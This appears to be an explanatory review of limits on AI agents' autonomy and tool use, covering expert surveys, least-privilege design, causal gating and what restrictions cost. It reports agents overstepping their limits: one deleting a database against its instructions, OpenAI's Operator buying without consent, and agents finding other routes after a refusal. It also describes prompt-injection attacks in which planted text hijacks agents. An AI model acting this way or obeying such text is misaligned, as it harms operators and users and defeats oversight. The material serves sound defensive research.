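# Limiting AI autonomy and tool use to reduce catastrophic and infrastructure risks

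## What does it mean to restrict an AI system's autonomy or tools?

Limiting an AI model's autonomy and tool use means withholding some of the powers it could have, to reduce the harm that could come from them. A model may only answer questions in a chat window, but with extra software the same model may browse the web, run programs, send messages, spend money or operate machinery for hours unsupervised. Companies that sell access to large AI models decide how much those models can do without a person's help.

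People who favour limits on AI autonomy and tool use are mostly concerned about very large harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or the failure of power and water supplies. Sceptics answer that customers pay for the autonomy these limits remove, and that a skill useful to an attacker is usually useful to everybody else. Judging between these positions requires clear definitions, because writers use words like "capability" and "autonomy" for several different things.

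### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or visit a website. Developers turn it into an AI agent by placing it inside a program called a harness. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines with little human involvement.

The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and a terminal for running code. The model replies with a request that names a tool and supplies an input. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or something stops it. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this arrangement in a commercial service. Every tool in that service is called with a name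 and an input and returns text, whether it is a phone or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems). Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that a separate log records each model call, tool call and result, so that an operator can reconstruct a run afterwards.

The model's requests have no effect until the harness acts on them, so an operator can limit an agent without altering the model. The operator can remove a tool from the list, refuse certain requests, pause for a person's approval or end the loop after a set number of steps. Code execution weakens this control somewhat, because one approved request to run a program can set off thousands of operations that do not pass through the harness individually.

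Several parties can hold these controls. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer who connects the model to tools, and the user who sets the goal. In its scheduling assistant example, OpenAI trains the model and hosts the tools, another firm builds the app, and a customer tells the assistant which meetings to arrange. Both firms are deployers in this case. Any of the three parties could impose a limit, but each might assume that another already has.

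### Capability, propensity, affordance, permission

Limiting what an agent can reach differs from limiting what its model can do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish four properties that people often conflate. A system's capabilities are the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, with good prompting and ample resources. Its propensities are the behaviours it tends to display in use. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that the system has available, such as a network connection. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. For example, an agent may have access to a social media site and be able to read posts there, but lack permission to publish any. Permission to publish would be useless without access to the site.

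Capabilities and propensities are properties of the model, and developers have only imperfect means of changing them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out a programme for testing whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would be inclined to. An operator can change a model's affordances and permissions within hours, because they are part of its surroundings. Stix and colleagues recommend acting on these now, partly because researchers do not agree on which capabilities are dangerous or at what level.

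The terms "capability" and "affordance" do not yet have settled meanings. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a governance framework from late 2025, uses them almost the other way round. It counts executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, and applies "affordance" to the system's components and design.

### Where "capability restrictions" come from

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures, including "capability restrictions". The survey defined these as restrictions on risky capabilities of deployed models, such as advanced autonomy and tool use. Limits on autonomy would stop a model from assigning itself new sub-goals or carrying out long tasks. Limits on tool use would withhold function calls (structured requests to outside software) or web browsing.

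The label is misleading given the four terms above. Taking away a model's browser removes an affordance, and barring it from running for more than an hour removes a permission. The model keeps whatever skill it had and can use it again as soon as somebody restores the access. The limits are therefore easy to impose and adjust, but also easy to undo.

The survey took its definition from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report on what a developer should do when a model already on the market turns out to be dangerous. The report sorts the possible responses into five groups: restrictions on particular users, caps on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. Autonomy limits are in the capabilities and features group, along with output filters and shorter context windows (the amount of text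 a model can handle at once). The examples of autonomy limits are preventing a model from setting itself sub-goals in a loop and confining it to answering queries when it could otherwise execute tasks. Tool-use limits are in the use-case group, along with a ban on high-stakes applications, but the survey merged them with autonomy limits. Much of the report's table of responses comes from an appendix by Shevlane and colleagues, who wanted developers to adjust the terms of a release when tests gave cause for concern.

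The idea changed as it was borrowed. In 2023 it was an emergency measure with a trigger and an end. In one hypothetical scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Opposition forces then use such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, and lifts it several months later. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a developer might limit autonomy only in high-stakes applications. The survey's one-sentence definition specifies neither a trigger nor a duration, so it could describe a narrow restriction or a permanent limit on every product.

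The 2023 report also included a condition that was later dropped. It covers only models that the developer hosts and that customers reach through an interface. It treats the restrictions as largely unenforceable for open-source models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and whoever runs it also chooses the harness.

### Autonomy comes in degrees

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, and regulators and carmakers now use a similar scale for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. It proposes five levels,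 each named after the role that remains for the user.

Their illustration keeps everything else fixed, including the model, the tools, the computer and the request. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | Role of the user | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent offers search terms or summaries |
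| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; they divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, asking for the user's views; the user can pause it or request changes but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it needs something, such as a password or a sign-off on a consequential action |
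| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs and has an emergency off-switch |

The model is equally capable in all five rows, so a developer can choose the level. A strong model can run at level 1, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which grows with the number of tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency. One with many tools that regularly stops to ask its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy. The survey's two kinds of restriction correspond fairly closely to these two properties, and a developer can tighten either without changing the other.

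Neighbouring levels can differ less in practice than on paper. The full version of the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that fails to do so alone. If a simple approval from the user is enough for the level 4 agent to succeed, the two carry similar risks. The essay also raises the concerns that users may approve everything without reading it and that agents cannot reliably tell which of their actions are consequential enough to need approval. Moving a product from level 5 to level 4 may therefore do little to reduce risk if the approver is busy.

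User involvement is also only one scale for measuring autonomy. A table in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists several others. One is based on whether a human or the model determines each step and the range of available actions. Another is based on the length of the tasks a system can complete, from a few minutes up to a day. The survey's phrase about long tasks fits this last scale, which need not correspond to the user's role, since an agent could work all day alongside a collaborator or for ninety seconds unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so the practical question is usually how autonomous a product should be on a given scale.

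### Four routes to harm

Whether a limit on action helps depends on how the harm comes about. Shavit and colleagues distinguish failures, in which an agent does its job badly or harmfully, from vulnerabilities, which let an attacker take an agent over, and from abuses, in which somebody uses an agent for a harmful purpose. For present purposes it helps to divide harmful use again, according to who carries out the act. That gives four routes:

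- Malfunction: an operator's own agent does damage that nobody asked for. In one hypothetical case from the white paper, a user asks for ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. An agent with access to the controls of a pumping station could make a more serious mistake.
- Hijacking: an outsider gains control of somebody else's agent, for example by planting instructions in a document that the agent will read.
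- Directed misuse: a user tells an agent to do harm, and the agent works as its user intends.
- Advice: a person asks a model for information or a plan, and then does the harmful thing personally.

Limits on autonomy and tools work best against malfunction and hijacking. An agent that cannot make purchases will not buy a plane ticket by mistake, and a hijacker gains only the access that the agent already had. In both cases the operator also wants the limit in place, at least until it becomes inconvenient. In directed misuse, the user wants the limit removed and has a reason to look for a system without one.

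These limits don't apply to advice, because the model only returns text for a person to act on and the harness has no action to block. A chatbot with no tools, at the lowest level of autonomy, can still explain something dangerous to somebody who should not know it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy. Developers have other measures for advice, such as output filters, refusal training, and checks on who the user is. The boundary blurs when an agent searches databases or runs calculations for a malicious user. That part of the work uses tools, and it makes sense to count it as directed misuse.

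### A simple accounting model

A rough formula shows how much these distinctions matter. Take one kind of risk, and let the total be the harm expected from AI when no limit is in place. Then:

Reduction in risk = s × c × e

Here s is the share of the expected harm that comes through the AI's own actions, and the remaining 1 − s comes through advice. The factor c is the share of the harm in s that arises on systems that comply with the limit, once users have had the chance to switch to systems that do not. On the compliant systems, the limit stops a share e of the harmful actions, weighted by the damage they would do. The factors multiply because c and e are each a share of the harm covered by the factor before.

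Two invented cases illustrate the arithmetic. The numbers are not estimates of anything.

The limit is equally good at stopping harmful actions in two cases, with e = 0.7 in both. In the first, most of the harm comes from people who take advice and act on it themselves, and many of the others can find an unrestricted system. With s = 0.3 and c = 0.6, the limit reduces the risk by 0.126, or about 13%. In the second, nearly all the harm would come from agents that firms run inside their own operations, and few of those firms switch to another system. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.9, the reduction is 0.567, or about 57%, which is four and a half times as large.

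A high value for one factor can't make up for a low value for another. Better engineering improves e but not s, and if s is 0.3, even a flawless limit applied to every AI system would leave 70% of the harm in place.

Raising one factor can also lower another. Suppose that, in the case with the 57% reduction, a regulator tightens the limit until it stops 90% of harmful actions, but the stricter products annoy customers and c falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The reduction becomes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 49%. In this example, tightening the limit reduces harm further only if c stays above 0.7.

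Sienicki and Sienicki warn that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula would obscure important differences among the mechanisms of harm, and this formula has the same weakness. The factor c is likely to be much lower for directed misuse than for malfunction, because an attacker will go to more trouble than an honest business to find an unrestricted system. A more careful calculation would work out the product separately for malfunction, hijacking and directed misuse, then add the results. Cases where an agent refuses to act but the person asks for instructions and does the job by hand should not count towards e, because the limit has stopped an action without preventing the harm. The formula also leaves out the useful work that a restricted agent no longer does, some of which would have prevented harm.

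Even so, it helps in interpreting expert opinion on such limits. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it well and that a capable regulator oversaw compliance. Those assumptions push e towards its upper end and probably raise c as well, so a favourable rating is weak evidence of how many users would switch or how well the limit would work in practice.

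## How do experts rate such limits, and how far can the ratings be trusted?

Experts see some value in limits on autonomy and tools, but they seem to prefer other measures. In a survey published in November 2024, Uuk and colleagues picked out eight measures as priorities, and capability restrictions were not among them. Respondents who commented on the restrictions thought they could do a good deal to reduce weapons and infrastructure risks, but gave reasons why they might not work in practice.

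### What the survey measured

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, and 76 of them, about a quarter, responded. The questionnaire covered four areas of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as energy; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. Respondents rated each measure's effectiveness on a five-point scale or marked it "not feasible". They also chose a preferred set of ten measures.

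Three measures were rated highest: sharing reports of safety incidents and security information, outside audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of respondents considered each effective in all four areas, and more than 40% included each in their preferred ten. For comparison, if respondents had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have been included by about 37% of them.

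All three leading measures produce information. An audit that uncovers a dangerous ability reduces no risk until somebody acts on the finding, for example by taking away some of the model's tools. O'Brien and colleagues designed their restrictions for that situation. Asking people to choose among measures therefore treats some measures as alternatives when they would be used in sequence, and a restriction might deserve a higher ranking as a follow-up to an audit than it gets when judged alone.

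The ratings also don't measure how much harm a limit would prevent. No point on the five-point scale corresponds to a given percentage reduction in risk, so two respondents who gave the same score could have expected very different effects. The survey can still help show which measures experts favour.

### What the respondents wrote

In the most favourable comments, experts said that limits on autonomy and tool use could significantly reduce CBRN and infrastructure risks. This is easier to accept for infrastructure than for CBRN weapons, where more of the harm could come through an AI's advice.

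Other comments were about two obstacles. One was that economic incentives favour autonomous systems, so companies would resist the limits or look for ways round them. The other was that a dangerous capability is hard to isolate from the useful ones around it. The first objection would apply even to a limit that worked perfectly, whereas the second is about whether anybody could design a limit that removes the danger and leaves a product worth having.

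Some respondents worried that restrictions could drive development underground. If that happened, the limits might increase the risk. A company that hosts a model can log what its customers' agents do and cut off an account, but it can no longer do either once a customer moves to a model running on private hardware. The customers most likely to move would include those the company most wanted to watch. How much this matters depends on how good the unrestricted alternatives are, which the survey did not ask about.

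Another suggestion was to design restrictions around risk scenarios rather than functions. For example, an agent that books holidays needs to browse the web, and the worst likely outcome is a bad booking. But if an agent connected to a water company's control system can browse, an outsider could plant instructions on a page that it reads. A rule based on function would ban or allow browsing for both agents, while a rule based on the scenario would forbid combining open web access with control of equipment, so the holiday agent could still browse.

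This is close to O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that developers might limit autonomy only in high-stakes applications. It seems better than a blanket ban, but such a rule is harder to write because the dangerous combinations have to be foreseen, and the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know what its customers will connect to it.

### Why so few called the limits infeasible

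At least 91% of respondents treated each of the 27 measures as feasible. The three highest shares of "not feasible" answers were 9%, 8% and 7%, so at most 7% of respondents, or about five people, rated capability restrictions as not feasible. This at first seems to conflict with the comments.

The way the question was asked explains most of the puzzle. Uuk and colleagues used "not feasible" to mean that the science was too immature for the measure to work, and respondents had to assume that the measure would be legally binding and well implemented. So an expert who believed that no company would ever give up autonomous products voluntarily should still have left the "not feasible" box unticked.

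The difficulty of isolating capabilities is a scientific matter, so it could have shown up in the answers. It did not, probably because the survey's definition also covers crude limits, such as switching off browsing and code execution for all customers, which any company can do immediately. A company needs to isolate capabilities only if it wants to block the dangerous uses and keep the rest, and respondents did not have to say which kind of limit they meant.

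Only 24 people, less than a third of the sample, commented on feasibility, and people with doubts have more reason to comment. The comments are therefore a useful list of objections but little evidence of how widely experts share them. The feasibility figure shows that few respondents thought the limits were technically infeasible.

### Who answered, and when

The sample included few of the specialists most relevant to this measure. Twelve people (15.8%) were experts on CBRN risks and eight (10.5%) were experts on critical infrastructure. Six (7.9%) came from industry, although people in industry know most about what customers would pay for and which restrictions engineers could maintain.

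Percentages from groups this small can mislead. Suppose eight of the 12 CBRN specialists approved of a measure. Even if the 12 were a random sample of all such specialists, a 95% confidence interval for the true level of support would run from about 39% to 86%. With the full sample of 76 people, 60% support gives a narrower but still wide interval, from 49% to 71%. Small gaps between measures in the rankings may therefore be due to chance.

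The respondents were also not a random sample. About 227 of those invited did not take part, and people who care about reducing AI risk were presumably more willing to assess 27 ways to reduce it. Three of the six authors, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. This may have affected who replied, but it is no reason to discard the answers.

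*Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), an earlier survey, suggests that experts in this field approve of almost any safety measure put to them. Of the 92 people approached, 51 gave their views on what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most cognitive work). On average, they agreed with all 50 statements in the survey. About 98% endorsed safety restrictions on how people use models, and the same share endorsed four other practices. Because nearly everything was approved, approval of any one measure carries little information. A measure's absence from a list of eight priorities is more informative, because measures had to compete for a place on it.

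Another problem is that the ratings date from 2024, when few respondents could have had much experience of agents doing real work. According to KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, adoption of AI agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33% in the second. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the ratings. Wider use gives AI systems more opportunities to do harm through their own actions, which makes limits on those actions more valuable, but it also means that more businesses would lose agents they rely on.

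### What experts have said since

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. They treated limits on autonomy and tool use as part of the wider problem of how to avoid giving a system hazardous capabilities, and divided that problem by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). Risk generally rises with each, and systems that combine all three are the hardest to control.

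A robotic lawnmower is highly autonomous but narrow and not very intelligent. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely competent at that one task but does not act on its own. On this view, even a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could only drive. The scheme implies that limiting just one of autonomy, generality and intelligence may be enough, and that a designer can choose the one the customer needs least.

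Researchers have a different main method for limiting each property. Sandboxes restrict autonomy. Machine unlearning, a family of techniques, reduces generality by suppressing what a trained model can do in a chosen field, such as work with dangerous pathogens. Developers can limit intelligence by matching the model to the job, since many everyday requests do not need the most capable system available.

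The survey's capability restrictions fall mostly under autonomy. The objection about isolating capabilities applies most strongly to limits on generality, where unlearning has to separate dangerous from harmless knowledge inside the model. An operator can take away a tool without making that separation, although the tool may be as useful to honest customers as to attackers. Some of the doubt respondents expressed in 2024 may therefore apply more to unlearning than to the limits they were rating.

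The Singapore participants thought that developers had many techniques for limiting all three properties in safety-critical work, but that these were not always reliable or competitive in practice. "Competitive" presumably means that a restricted system must do the job about as well as an unrestricted one, or customers will choose the unrestricted one. This is the incentives objection again, raised this time by a group that included staff of the companies concerned.

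The participants were more definite about agents. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing them, starting with least privilege, the security rule that a program or person gets only the access the task requires. The principles also include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. Three years earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had proposed such limits as an emergency measure, and the document now recommends them as a starting point for any agent. The participants also judged that preventing harm would not be enough alone, and made hardening society against failures and misuse a separate research priority.

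This was a research agenda, and the participants did not vote on how much any method would reduce risk. They left policy research out of scope, so the document does not address whether a legal requirement would make the limits hold. A text meant to reflect broad agreement also tends to omit points on which its contributors disagree.

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), provides numbers for risks, though not for individual measures. It reports an MIT-led Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. The panel assessed 24 risks in late 2025 under two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments carried on as they were, and in the other, they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

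Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest expected severity. This category covers systems that develop, acquire or receive abilities such as weapons development, cyber-offence and spreading copies of themselves. With no new mitigations, the panel's average estimate of the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate stayed above 10%, as it did for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel therefore expected all the pragmatic measures together to cut the chance by at most a little over half. Severe limits on autonomy might cut it further, but might also be too burdensome to count as pragmatic.

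Saeri and colleagues describe these probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Their threshold for catastrophe was also broad. More than a million deaths qualified, but so did more than $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. An expert who gave a high figure may therefore have been thinking of financial damage. The study provides little information about power and water in particular, because it grouped utilities with shops and transport companies in one sector.

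The ratings do lend some support to the doubts about incentives. Experts gave competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities, 3.49 out of 5. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the results, argues that a developer who slows down for safety is put at a competitive disadvantage, so voluntary action is not enough.

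The later judgements are not fully independent of each other or of the 2024 survey. Tim Schreier, one of Uuk's co-authors, contributed to the Singapore document. Stephen Casper, one of the Singapore document's lead writers, and Brian Tse, a member of its steering committee, also co-wrote the MIT study, and many of that study's co-authors served on its panel. Similar conclusions from the three exercises may partly reflect the same people answering related questions.

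## How are the limits enforced, and what do they cost in usefulness?

Experts in the 2024 survey had to assume that companies would implement each limit well. Implementing a limit well takes several controls at different points between a model's request and its effect on the world. Some of these controls barely reduce an agent's usefulness, but one design more than halved the share of tasks completed in a published test. Asking a person for permission, the most familiar control, catches far fewer dangerous actions than its users probably expect.

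### The path of a tool call

A limit can take effect before the model makes a request, while the harness handles the request, or when a tool carries it out. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, places software checks at the middle stage, between the model's request and the tool.

Suppose a shop's agent answers customers' emails, and the model requests a £400 refund. The operator could have prevented this by leaving refunds off the list of tools, but agent software often offers every tool for every job. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, found that OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running agents, gives the model at least 15 tools by default, though summarising a document takes one. Their system, AgentWarden, cuts the list to four for summarising a document.

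AgentWarden also inspects each call before it runs. Fixed rules block shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) and suspicious inputs in about a tenth of a millisecond. A small language model then checks most of the remaining calls, which takes about 0.8 seconds. The shop could add its own rule to reject any refund larger than the original order.

A call that passes these checks can still do only what the tool's access rights allow. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* points out that one tool often permits many actions. A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, may let an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. Read-only access would let it read the changes but not commit code. Under the same restriction, the shop's agent could look up any order and propose a refund, but a member of staff would have to issue it. Separating proposing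 from executing matters even more in industrial plants. A sandbox that blocks network connections to all but a few listed addresses leaves a hijacked agent with few places to send the customer records it can read.

Credentials need limits too, because an agent inherits whatever keys and privileges are on its computer. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes a company assistant with broad rights over the firm's source code. An employee who has no access to a project can get its contents by asking the assistant. Goel proposes a token that carries only the rights of the employee who is asking. If the token also expires within minutes, a thief has little time to use it.

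Caps on an agent's steps, spending and running time restrict the total damage it can do when each call looks acceptable on its own. With a daily cap of £1,000, the shop's agent can't lose more than that in refunds a day, even if someone has completely fooled it. Human approval is usually the last check before an action is carried out, though the business receiving the request may add its own. Shavit and colleagues note that the airline could have required a human's consent before selling the unwanted plane ticket to Japan.

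Shutting down an agent prevents further tool calls but doesn't reverse earlier ones. The shutdown is also incomplete unless the operator cancels the agent's credentials and stops any programs it started. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on attacks but little on revoking an agent's access, and 37 of the 50 papers they reviewed were preprints.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could instead write "never refund more than £100" in the agent's instructions. But the model receives that instruction as text, along with customers' emails, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the instruction over a conflicting email. Stix and colleagues mention an agent that deleted an entire database even though its instructions forbade changes to the code. In another case, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although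 OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before buying anything.

Goel ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten times on files that contained planted instructions, and it followed them nine times. Filtering the files first only reduced this to five, because planted instructions are hard to tell from legitimate text. In Sidik and Rokach's tests, planted text led a small Qwen model to request shell commands, which AgentWarden blocked, while a DeepSeek model declined to make the requests. A model that declines such requests adds protection, but an operator who enforces a limit outside the model doesn't have to rely on that.

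The harness has to reject calls to tools the agent is not allowed to use. If it leaves a tool off the list it gives the model but still runs any call that names it, the limit is only another instruction. Blocking one route may also leave others open. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another way after a user refuses permission. Some participants had seen agents do more than they were asked to while staying within the permissions they had been given.

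### Deciding which limits to set

Before an operator can apply least privilege, somebody has to work out what access the task requires. Stix and colleagues propose a procedure in which the operator starts with the deployment context, meaning both the system's use and its setting. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps to aim weapons, though both work in a military setting. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and if complexity or lack of time would let one failure set off others. Stix and colleagues put critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research in this group. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

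Next the operator cuts affordances, asking whether the task needs each one and what else it would make possible. An email account for receiving invoices, for example, also lets the agent write to strangers. The operator then uses permissions to narrow the remaining affordances, perhaps by letting the agent read messages but not send them. The operator should also consider how much oversight each permission gives up. Permission to run any code on a machine gives up a great deal, since the agent can then act without anybody noticing. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise at fixed intervals and whenever the risks change.

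Several AI companies organise their safety policies around capability thresholds instead, which are levels of skill at which a company promises extra safeguards. Stix and colleagues agree that capabilities would be the ideal basis for preventing loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. But researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and even about whether a dangerous system would have to be able to copy itself. Thresholds also tend to cover one capability at a time, when the danger might come from several together. Companies' thresholds differ even for the same field. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold refers to automating the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind's refers to how much a system has accelerated AI development.

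An operator can decide what an agent may access without settling any of this, which is a good reason to start there. But the procedure doesn't determine how much restriction is enough, and it can't fully replace capability tests, since permissions that are safe for a weak model may be unsafe for one that can use them in unexpected ways. Stix and colleagues expect the approach to become less effective over time, because future systems may persuade people to grant more access or may bypass the limits, and the rewards for granting access will probably grow.

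### Risk-aware causal gating

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, turn least privilege into a calculation that software repeats before every step. Each tool has a contract, which specifies:

- its preconditions R, the facts that must hold before it can run
- its effects E, the facts that it adds
- its cost, which is 1 for every tool in their experiments
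- its risk level: low for reading, medium for reversible changes, high for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer money
- its authorisations α, the approvals or checks that a medium- or high-risk tool requires

Let s be the set of facts established so far. A low-risk tool can run when R ⊆ s, meaning that all its preconditions are already in s. A riskier tool must also satisfy α ⊆ s. Even then, the agent sees it only if it comes next on the best path to the user's goal. The software scores each possible path as follows and picks the lowest score:

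score = total cost + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools count 0 towards total risk, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The operator chooses λ, which determines how many extra steps the software will take to avoid risk. A risk-free path that is k steps longer than a path with one high-risk tool scores better if λ is greater than k/4. At the default of λ = 2, the software would therefore take up to seven extra steps to avoid one high-risk action.

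If the next tool lacks an authorisation, the software hides it and offers a safer tool that could obtain the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, the software stops and asks for outside help. Authorisations can come only from trusted sources, such as the user or a system check, and not from retrieved text, which an attacker may have written.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on simulated email, calendar and file tasks with a library of 100 tools. In 80 of the 182 tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorised to use it. They tried three versions of a malicious instruction in each of those 80 tasks, for a total of 240 attacks per method. The agent was a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever the tool named in the instruction was visible, which is the worst case.

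All the attacks succeeded when the agent could see every tool. Showing only the tools that could currently run reduced the success rate to 75%, and showing only the next tool on the shortest path reduced it to 25%. Causal gating reduced it to zero, and the agent still completed every task. But at λ = 0.5, completion fell to 89% because the agent got stuck on tasks that had a risky shortcut.

For each of seven language models, the high-risk call went through in 25% of attacks without the authorisation check and in none with it. The check made the models process about 17% more text per task. The agreement among the models deserves less weight because Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, and 25% is just the share of the 80 tasks that contained a risky short cut. The harness also forced the models to choose a tool where possible, so they may have had few other options.

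The protection depends on who can supply an authorisation. When Iyer and Suresh Babu allowed the planted text to contain forged authorisations, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Some of the benchmark's authorisations were also lenient. For example, reading an email counted as approval to delete it. With a check that weak, only the path calculation keeps the deletion tool hidden.

### An agent that orders laboratory supplies

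Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to buy a box of filters. The contracts might look like this, with invented details:

| Tool | Preconditions | Effect | Risk | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Item name | Quote | Low | None |
| Draft | Quote | Draft order | Medium | Valid project account |
| Send | Draft order | Invoice | High | Manager's approval |
| Pay | Invoice | Paid order | High | Finance office's confirmation |

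Two more low-risk tools ask the manager and the finance office for their decisions. The login system has already confirmed the project account.

At the start, the agent sees only the search tool. One supplier's page contains hidden text instructing the agent to pay a deposit to a stranger. The model may believe the text, but it has no payment tool to call. Once it has a quote, it sees the drafting tool. Sending the draft is the next step, but this needs the manager's approval, so the software passes the request to the manager. The sending tool appears after the manager agrees. The payment tool stays hidden until the invoice has arrived and the finance office has confirmed it.

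This path has six steps and a total risk of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so at λ = 2 it scores 6 + 2 × 9 = 24. The building's storeroom may also have the filters, but getting them would take eight steps, two medium-risk and the rest low-risk. That path scores 8 + 2 × 2 = 12, and the software would choose it if the user doesn't mind where the filters come from. With λ = 0 it would choose the purchase, which takes fewer steps.

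The software checks that someone has approved the order, but that person must judge whether the order is sound. A supplier's page could lead the model to draft an order for 100 boxes, and probably only the manager would notice. The approval must also apply to that exact draft, or the agent could change the order afterwards. A manager who wanted to buy something dangerous could approve the order, so the method protects much better against hijacking and malfunction than against directed misuse.

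### Harmless tools in combination

Causal gating rates each tool separately, and Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that this misses tools that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the laboratory's agent can read unpublished results, browse suppliers' websites and send email. Each ability is ordinary, but an attacker could exploit all three by placing instructions on a web page that make the agent email the results to a competitor. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Goel cites, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

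Goel tested another combination, in which an agent could run an automated pipeline of the sort software teams use to test and release code. Such pipelines often have wider privileges than the agent that starts them. Secrets leaked through the pipeline's scripts in all ten runs. When Goel added a policy check on the scripts, no secrets leaked in any of the ten runs.

Reviewing every combination of tools in advance soon becomes impractical. Fifteen tools make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. The benchmark in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) averages 33 tools per task, enough for 528 pairs and 5,456 groups of three.

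Some designs control where information can go. CaMeL translates the user's request into a fixed program and tracks data as the program runs. Text from a web page might fill in a price, but it can't add a step to the program. A rule can also keep private data out of messages to strangers. Progent is a looser design that generates a least-privilege policy from the user's request and applies it to every later tool call, according to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026).

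### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL's security makes an agent less useful because a fixed program can't adapt when the agent learns something unexpected. In tests reported in *AgentSys* (2026), an undefended agent completed 63.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 30.0% with CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL.

Other restrictions cost much less:

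| Restriction | Source | Tasks completed, without and with | Attacks or unsafe runs, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *AgentSys* | 63.5%, 30.0% | 30.7%, 0% |
| AgentWarden | Sidik and Rokach | 90.7%, 89.7% | 90.3%, 88.9% |
| Causal gating | Iyer and Suresh Babu | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| Shorter list of tools | Goel | 70%, 60% | 40%, 0% |
| Secrets removed from the agent's computer | Goel | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% |

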